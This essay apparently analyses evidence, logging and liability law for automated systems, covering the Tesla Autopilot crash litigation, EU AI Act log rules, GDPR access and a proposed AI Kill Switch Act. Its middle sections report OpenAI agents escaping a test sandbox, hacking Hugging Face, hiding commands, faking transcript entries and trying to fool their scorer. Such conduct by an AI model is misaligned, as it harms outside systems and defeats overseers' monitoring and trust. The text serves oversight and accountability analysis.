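The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that the car was defective. Tesla admitted it had held the data from the start, but called its failure to find them a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight.

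In an April 2025 order, Bloom largely accepted Tesla's account. She found too little evidence that the company had intended to withhold or destroy anything, and noted that the plaintiffs now had the data more than three months before the trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs related to the snapshot.

Her reasoning is sound when the data turns up, but it gives custodians little incentive to search carefully. Tesla had to repay what its opponents had spent finding the data. If the police had scrapped the computers or an update had overwritten the snapshot, the plaintiffs might never have learned that Tesla had received it, and the court would have had nothing to penalise. Bad faith is also hard to prove when most of the evidence about a deletion is on the suspected company's servers.

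Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified at the trial that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. In its later motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

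### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear how much the missing data affected the verdict.

Tesla argued that the data had a large and unfair effect. According to its motion for a new trial, the plaintiffs called three witnesses to testify only about the data. Bloom then ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs tell the jury that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla replied that what a company does with data after a crash can't make a car's design more or less defective. It also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was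 not on the jury, so her opinion is weak evidence of what persuaded it.

Tesla makes a good logical point about the design. Still, a company's reluctance to produce a record can suggest that it expected the record to harm its case, and juries commonly draw that inference. In this case, though, the judge had already found proof only of a poor search, not of reluctance.

In its defence, Tesla also said that McGee was speeding, overrode the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and drove through a stop sign while reaching for his phone. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

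Bloom rejected the motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She held that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In September 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). As of 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

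### The Florida crash under German law

Section 63a would not have applied to McGee's car, because the German rule starts at Level 3 and Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road throughout. This is an odd threshold for crash data, since drivers and manufacturers can also dispute who was in control of a Level 2 car. The plaintiffs, for example, said that Tesla had wrongly told the court that Autopilot was off before the crash.

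If section 63a had covered the car, Benavides Leon's family could have asked McGee for the data within weeks. They would only have had to show that his car was in the accident and that they needed the data for their claim. The data should have shown when Autopilot was on, without a lawsuit and years of argument over Tesla's servers. But the section doesn't cover camera images, radar readings or the car's planned path, so it still wouldn't have given the family a right to the snapshot.

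The plaintiffs' request could also have been too late. They first asked Tesla for the crash data four years after the crash, when the German deadline for deletion would already have passed. A direct right to the data might have led them to ask sooner, but injured people can only ask in time if they know the record exists.

German crash victims depend less on the carmaker's data when they claim against the car's keeper. The keeper is generally liable for harm the car causes, up to a statutory maximum, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Under German law, McGee's victims could therefore have claimed against him without showing whether he or the car was in control. They would still have needed evidence of a defect to claim against Tesla.

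### When the owner has nothing to hand over

A duty on the owner or keeper achieves little if only the manufacturer has a usable copy. Investigators knew of this problem before the Florida crash. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla stored crash data in a format that only the company could read, so federal accident investigators needed its cooperation. They can read an aircraft's flight recorder without the manufacturer's help.

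Germany has partly addressed this for Level 4 cars, which can drive without human supervision in approved areas. A 2021 text from the Bundestag, the German parliament, requires manufacturers to equip these cars so that the keeper can store the required data and choose how the car stores and transmits data. The keeper can then share the stored data with an injured person, but the manufacturer's duty covers only the data that the law lists.

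Outside experts may find it harder to recover crash data in future. Greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tighter security has a legitimate purpose, because an outsider who can read a car's computer may also learn where its owner has been. The tachograph avoids this conflict between security and access because police have their own access card.

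Overwriting is easier to prevent. American rules already require an event data recorder to lock its data when an airbag goes off, and regulators could require the same for a snapshot. After uploading the snapshot, the car would keep its own copy until an investigator had copied it or a set period had passed. This would take up some storage space.

The operator of an AI agent can be in McGee's position, because if the agent runs on the developer's servers, the detailed log may exist only there. A law that requires the operator to share the log would then do little for an injured person, so the duty to preserve and disclose a record would have to apply to whoever holds a copy. It would also help if the developer's system automatically sent the operator a receipt for each log it stored, with the time and a hash of the contents, since the plaintiffs in Florida had to take a computer from a wreck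 to find their receipt.

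## The 2026 Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym and had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face found much of its evidence on a rented computer that belonged to neither company.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the two companies took a week after the intrusion ended to work out whose agents they were. News of another intrusion by an OpenAI agent, into an Australian government health portal, took much longer to reach the people affected.

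### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and was replacing the stolen credentials, but it did not know which language model the agents used. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

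A fuller timeline followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which gives a count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That count depends on evidence from outside Hugging Face's own systems. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the rented computer they had used as a base, and it then matched them with its own records. Because it recovered only some of the logs, the true number of actions is probably higher.

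Hugging Face had the logs but could not immediately read all of them, because the agents had encrypted many of their commands and files. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This decoded most of the material in hours, when the work would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

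### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, the answer came from a separate alarm on 19 July, when a security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own research computers. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found an account on an outside service where the agents had been storing files.

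On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the next day that its agents were responsible.

The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without help. But it was weak evidence on its own, because intruders often work through other people's computers, as these agents did with the rented one. The match became convincing once both companies had independently found the same credentials and account.

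OpenAI also made the connection partly by chance. The activity that set off the alarm was an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a shared internal store of software packages as a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym test. The staff on call traced the activity to the message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and staff discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet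 a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They resemble the 97 emails that nobody at Knight acted on. They would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prove negligence, but Hugging Face could not have found any of them in its own logs.

### What the investigators were given

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

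They received a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received a growing set of transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its written reasoning as well as its actions.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
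| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

The investigators estimated these shares by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. In the second visit's sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the source of only three. A later search by OpenAI found six. With the final set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. This check applied Zhao's method of comparing two records to a real case, and it exposed a serious gap in the early transcripts. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so an investigator who accepted them as complete would have missed most of what happened.

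To its credit, OpenAI supplied the larger set after the investigators had pointed out the problem in two drafts. Still, OpenAI provided both the transcripts and the message board, so the comparison can show that the two match, but not that OpenAI handed over everything. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

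The surviving transcripts were also missing some activity, which was lost when the agents' computing environments reset. At least 96 contained commands that agents had faked, though the fakes that investigators found were small and obvious tests. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test, half of their estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Large errors make it harder to match an agent's action to an entry in a victim's log.

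Most transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. Hugging Face, by contrast, had analysed its logs with a model that had no part in the events.

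### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and attempts at concealment, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had responded, or whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone else.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

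A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted outsiders to have the same access as US transport accident investigators. METR itself had asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such investigations to examine how training produced the behaviour, and accepted that this could take weeks or months.

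The criticism of the scope is fair, because the excluded questions are the most likely to decide who should pay. Within that scope, the investigators got far more information than the Florida police got from Tesla.

### What the commands alone could not show

The summary of Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as "the agent", but OpenAI's records showed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hundreds of agents working through shared accounts and a shared base can look like a single agent to the target.

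The agents' motive was even harder to establish. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the answers to their exercises, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had decided that their exercises were impossible, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. The agents' commands fit both explanations. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the public account replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

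Asymmetric Security, a security company, reported that agents had obscured their traces on outside services, but was unsure whether they meant to. That doubt is reasonable, because agents may encrypt a file and split it into pieces to hide it, or split it only because the service limits the size of each message. Their reasoning can sometimes show which purpose they had. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed tampering with their transcripts, the purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer. But at least one agent also gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, which would have misled a person who read nothing else.

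### What a rate limit would have caught

Press accounts often round the intrusion up to five days, which would make the average rate for its 17,600 actions about 2.4 a minute. Hugging Face's timeline covers four days, 11 hours and 46 minutes, which gives 2.7 a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily totals. The averages below use those totals and assume that each day runs from midnight to midnight UTC.

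| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 |

A cap of 10 actions a minute would therefore have had little effect, even on the busiest day. A token bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains 10 a minute would have let through up to 64,670 actions over the whole period, almost four times as many as Hugging Face counted. It would have refused an action only during a burst, such as 21 actions in one minute. There may well have been bursts, but daily totals can't show them.

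That calculation assumes that all the agents shared one bucket. If each agent had its own bucket, the 700 agents could have taken 7,000 actions a minute indefinitely. The recovered actions average only about 25 per agent over the whole intrusion.

None of the investigators tested other limits, so the rest of this comparison is analysis based on their figures. A cap on total actions would have worked better than a cap on the rate, but only with the right number, which is easier to choose in hindsight. If all the agents had shared a budget of 5,000 actions outside OpenAI's systems, they would have used it up early on 11 July, before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon. A budget of 10,000 would have lasted until about 4 p.m., which was probably too late.

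These agents were not supposed to reach outside systems at all, so the obvious limit on new outside destinations was zero. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct attempt to connect, but the agents then got out through the software store, which they were allowed to use. If the limit had covered only the agents' own connections, the monitoring would have shown them contacting one familiar internal service. Catching them would have required monitoring the store's own connections to the outside world and raising an alarm at the first unfamiliar one.

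The store was also where the agents were busiest. They left about 1.1 million entries on the message board between 7 and 13 July, because they cut large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Nearly all the entries came after the evening of 8 July, at roughly 150 a minute. A cap on writing to the store could have triggered within hours, although it would have had to let agents install software normally.

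OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached some goals that a single agent could not have. With fewer agents, they would have had less help from each other. But one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and others copied it. Capping the number of agents would have made such a discovery less likely but would not have ruled it out. Cutting off the message board would have made it harder for one agent's discovery to spread.

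A cap on how long each agent could work might have been more precise. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises agents discussed there. Stopping an agent after a long run of failures would have caught many of those involved, but it would also have undermined the test, since OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do.

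Counting the agents' own actions would have missed some of the activity. The agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds on each machine. A gate on the agents' tools would have counted the command that installed the program, but not what the program did afterwards.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August it learned.

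After a delay of 84 days, the victim may have no evidence of its own, because its website may already have deleted the logs of who requested which files. Even a 90-day retention period, which AWS uses for its history of gateway changes, would have left only six days to save the relevant entries. Once those entries were deleted, the government would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent read.

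The investigation by METR and Redwood could not have filled the gap. The agent reached the portal eight days before the start of the period OpenAI had set for the investigation, and intrusions into systems other than Hugging Face's were mostly outside its scope.

A duty to notify would therefore need two deadlines to be of much use. The first, for giving notice, would run from when the developer learns of an intrusion. The second would be for reviewing its agents' logs, because without that review the developer might never learn of the intrusion. The victim would also have to keep its logs for longer than the two periods combined.

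### What a victim can find out alone

The Hugging Face intrusion shows roughly how much an affected party can learn without the developer's help. The company detected and stopped the intrusion, worked out which of its machines and data the agents had reached, and recovered thousands of their commands. It used its own engineers, enough computing power to run a large AI model, and logs from a machine it did not own. A small business or local clinic would have few of these resources and might never notice such an intrusion.

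Even Hugging Face could not have learned from its own evidence how many agents there were, what their reasoning was or what OpenAI's earlier warnings were. It also could not have known whether OpenAI still held copies of its data. A court or the police might be able to force a developer to disclose this information, but they would first need to know which developer to ask.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Most of the evidence for or against that belief is in OpenAI's internal messages and alerts, so a prosecutor would need those as well as the agents' logs.

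When an agent reaches people's data through someone else's system, those people have less direct access to the evidence. A Hugging Face customer has to rely on Hugging Face to say whether the agents opened a private dataset. An Australian whose details were in a file on the Medicare portal would have to rely on the government, which heard about the intrusion from OpenAI.

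## European Union rules on keeping and seeing AI logs

The European Union's AI Act requires developers and operators of certain AI systems to keep logs and lets the authorities see them. People affected by a system's decisions may have a right to an explanation under the Act, but they have to use other laws, mainly those on data protection and product liability, to get the log.

### The articles on logs

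The duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. *Article 12* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log must help the developer and operator monitor the system and identify risks. The article leaves most of the log's contents open, and Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

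The rules set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. It doesn't have to include the input for searches that found no match.

Two other articles cover retention. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the developer's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the operator's. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Because the duty depends on who controls the logs, it can apply to a developer that holds the only copy, unlike the German rule on car data. But if a cloud company stores the log for both, they could still dispute who controls it.

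Article 18 requires the developer to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. An investigator may therefore be able to read how an agent was supposed to work long after its logs are gone.

Article 21 requires developers to give a national authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Operators have a more general duty to cooperate. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authority under Article 85, and the authority can then ask for the log. The authority has no duty to show the log to the complainant, and confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on.

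Only Article 86 among these provisions gives the affected person a direct right. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure.

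An explanation can help someone spot an obvious mistake, such as a wrong income figure on a loan application. It is less useful when the record itself is wrong. With a similar right, a subpostmaster might have been told only that Horizon showed a shortfall, which they already knew.

### What the Act leaves out

No article of the AI Act requires a tamper-evident log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave, but it does not cover an operator that edits its own log. Under Article 73, after a serious incident, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The article has no matching rule for the log.

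The Act also doesn't require an outside custodian for the log or give the affected party access to it. An operator that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, the importer or distributor, and the authorities, but this rule doesn't require it to inform the injured person.

EU law is much stricter about truck tachographs than AI logs, requiring seals, signed downloads and a separate card for the police. One reason is that the AI Act covers products as varied as exam-marking software and medical devices, so a single technical design would suit few of them. But lawmakers could have required tamper evidence without choosing a design, as the draft internet standard for agents does.

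### Which agents are covered, and from when

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as some machinery and medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification in either group doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent or how fast it can act.

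An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that writes code, answers email or books travel usually would not, even if it could delete a customer database. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have been outside the rules, since Annex III doesn't list tests of hacking skills. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

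*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows the first group. Under the amendment, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety component. In a factory, software that stops a machine when someone comes too close could still qualify as one, but an agent that only schedules the machine's work would not.

The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, as the National Law Review reports, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

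The product group may not face the full set of duties even after the later date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new paragraph that allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection. Those articles cover the developer's logging duties and the authorities' access under Article 21, but not the operator's duty to keep logs.

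### The draft logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 and the European one had gone out for comment. Both are planned for publication in mid-2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

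The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), goes beyond Article 12. It covers records of errors, possible attacks and human interventions, and requires documentation of what happens when the log's memory fills up. It also lists "user redress" as a possible purpose of logging.

The draft is weaker on tampering. In such standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Organisations "shall" identify their own requirements for protecting the log's integrity, and entries "should" preserve it over time, but logging only "can" include checks for alteration. An operator might satisfy all of these provisions without giving anyone outside the company a checkpoint.

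The draft has separate headings for access by third parties, users and providers, but none for affected people, who would presumably have to apply as third parties. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains that third parties need permission and must guarantee that they will store the log securely and delete it when they no longer need it. A hospital or an auditor can give that guarantee more easily than a private individual.

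CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* says that if a system could cause irreversible harm, the developer must set a log retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. For slow harms, such as an unfair rejection that an applicant discovers a year later, this could mean much more than six months. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log could show that a required approval never came. But it defines traceability as the ability of an authority or developer to reconstruct how the system worked, which leaves out people the system harmed.

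### What a person can learn under data protection law

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and ask what it uses the data for. This right applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. The request is normally free and needs no reason. The organisation has one month to answer, which it can extend by two more months if the request is complex.

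The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this right to access logs in June 2023 in *Pankki S*, case C-579/21. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, had learned that colleagues looked at his customer data in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank refused to name anyone. It explained that one of the clients he advised was owed money by someone with the same surname. Its auditors had wanted to know whether he was that person, which might have been a conflict of interest.

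The court held that he had a right to the dates and purposes of the consultations. This right covered consultations from before the GDPR began to apply, because he made his request four days after that date. He had no general right to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. A person can get those names only if the names are essential for that person to exercise their rights effectively, and only if the employees' rights are also taken into account.

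By the reasoning in *Pankki S*, an operator should have to disclose when its agent consulted a person's data and for what purpose. The court protected the employees' names because the employees had privacy rights. An agent has no such rights, so an operator would need another reason to withhold the agent's identity. The operator could still try to withhold the name of the employee who approved the action. No ruling has yet settled how *Pankki S* applies to agents.

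The right covers only data about the person who asks. An agent's rate limit, or an employee's override, may be crucial to a claim without being anyone's personal data.

### Disclosure in a product liability case

The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) can require disclosure of that kind of evidence. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

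Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the material is highly technical, the court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form.

If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage and its link to the defect, though the court can presume the link if the damage is typical of that defect. The defendant can try to disprove either presumption. Had such a rule covered the Florida crash, Tesla's failure to produce the snapshot might have led the court to presume a defect, in addition to making Tesla pay its opponents' expenses.

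A breach of mandatory safety rules leads to the same presumption. One example in the directive's recitals is a product that lacks a legally required logging function. From December 2027, a developer that sells a high-risk agent without the logging required by Article 12 could therefore be at a disadvantage if sued.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It is aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so an operator is normally liable only if it built the agent or substantially modified it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would also have let courts order operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

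Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. The directive's disclosure rule would be a considerable change in Germany, where courts have traditionally given claimants little access to an opponent's documents. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret their own law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't order disclosure that national law rules out.

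### A cancelled account

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to close online storage accounts that its clients no longer need. The developer put the agent on sale in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. On 1 March 2027 the agent enters a wrong customer number. The storage company closes the account of Anna, who has never dealt with the firm, and then deletes her family photographs.

Three parties each hold part of the evidence. The storage company has the closure request, its time and source, and a record of any check the company made. The firm has records of the task its employee set and any approval. The developer has the detailed log, including what the model read and which number it proposed.

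Closing a storage account is not an Annex III use, so neither the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs nor Article 86 applies. If all three companies keep their logs for six months anyway, they will have them until 1 September.

| Anna's route | Whom she asks | What she must show | What she can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection request | The storage company, then the firm | Who she is, and enough detail to find her data | Her own data, with dates and purposes | Reply within one month, or three if complex |
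| Product liability claim | The developer, through a court | Evidence that makes her claim plausible | Relevant evidence the developer still has | Three years to sue; the court sets the date for disclosure |
| Claim that the firm was careless | The firm, through a court | Whatever national law requires | Depends on national court rules | Depends on national law |

Anna doesn't know that the firm exists, so she has to start with the storage company. She can ask it for any available information about the source of the data in the closure request. If she writes on 5 April and the company takes the full three months, she learns the firm's name on 5 July and has eight weeks before its log disappears. If she doesn't notice the closure until June and writes on 5 June, the answer could come on 5 September, four days too late.

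Her first letter to the firm should therefore ask it to preserve the data as well as disclose them. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her require an organisation to keep her data for a legal claim after it no longer needs them itself. If the developer only handles the data on the firm's behalf, the firm has to pass her demand on to the developer. This right is probably her best protection against routine deletion, but it covers only data about her that have not already been deleted.

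To support the product claim, Anna can show that the account was hers, that the request contained the wrong number and that her photographs are gone. A court might well find that plausible. The developer could reply that the employee typed the wrong number and the agent only copied it, and the log would probably show whether that is true. If Anna had a free backup, or had lost only the money left in a prepaid account, the directive would not help her.

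If the developer deleted the log on 1 September under its normal schedule, the presumption may fail too, because Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal and the developer no longer has the log. Anna could then rely on a different rule, which lets the court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. National rules may also count against a company that destroys evidence, especially if it did so after receiving her letter. But she generally has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who made the product, so the log could be gone two and a half years before her deadline.

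Her simplest claim may be for breach of contract against the storage company, which closed her account at a stranger's request. She might win it without seeing the agent's log.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Keeping logs longer and letting more people see them would also affect the firm's clients, who are not involved in Anna's dispute but whose names and account details are in the same log. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning retention periods. Data protection law otherwise requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so keeping everything for three years in case someone sues would be hard to justify. Preserving only the entries about Anna once she complains would expose far fewer people.

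Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and a competitor could bring a weak claim through a customer just to see a detailed log. The Product Liability Directive lets courts restrict who reads confidential material, and its requirement to show a plausible claim should stop some attempts of this kind. Data protection law has a similar safeguard. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must submit the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see.

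ISO/IEC acknowledge that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storage is probably the smallest cost. At the 512 bytes per event measured for Agent Flight Recorder, an agent that acted every second for three years would produce about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full documents and screenshots would take much more space. Staff time is likely to cost more than storage, since someone has to find Anna's entries, remove other people's details and explain the rest to her. For a small bookkeeping firm, a few such requests could cost more than years of storage.

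## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals to slow AI systems

The European rules mostly concern the records of AI systems. The best-known American proposal of 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest AI companies to keep a way to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

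### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for instance as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The act exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A bookkeeping firm that only uses an agent would have no duties under the act.

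The revenue test may leave a gap for new models. If the test applies to each model separately, a model launched in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026 and would not be covered until January 2028. If it applies to all of a company's large models together, there is no gap. DHS could settle which reading applies, because it must update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year thereafter.

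### What the companies must be able to do

| Abilities that DHS must require | Further measures that DHS must consider requiring |
|---|---|
| Stop running the model | Slow the model down or give it less computing power |
| End users' access | Throttle users' access |
| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Disable one of the system's capabilities |
| Shut the system down | Move services to a backup or an earlier version |

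The AI Kill Switch Act lets DHS decide whether developers must be able to slow a system down. The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, lists throttling among the capabilities developers would be required to have. If DHS doesn't require this capability, it could later order a slowdown that a company has never built the means to carry out.

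The bill doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown in advance. DHS must verify that a shutdown worked, but only after the company confirms that it has carried out the order. Cancellation failed in some form in all six agent frameworks that Khan tested, which is a good reason to check earlier. The bill also excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days. Read literally, this provision could excuse a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency.

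### What triggers an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be any of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
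- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

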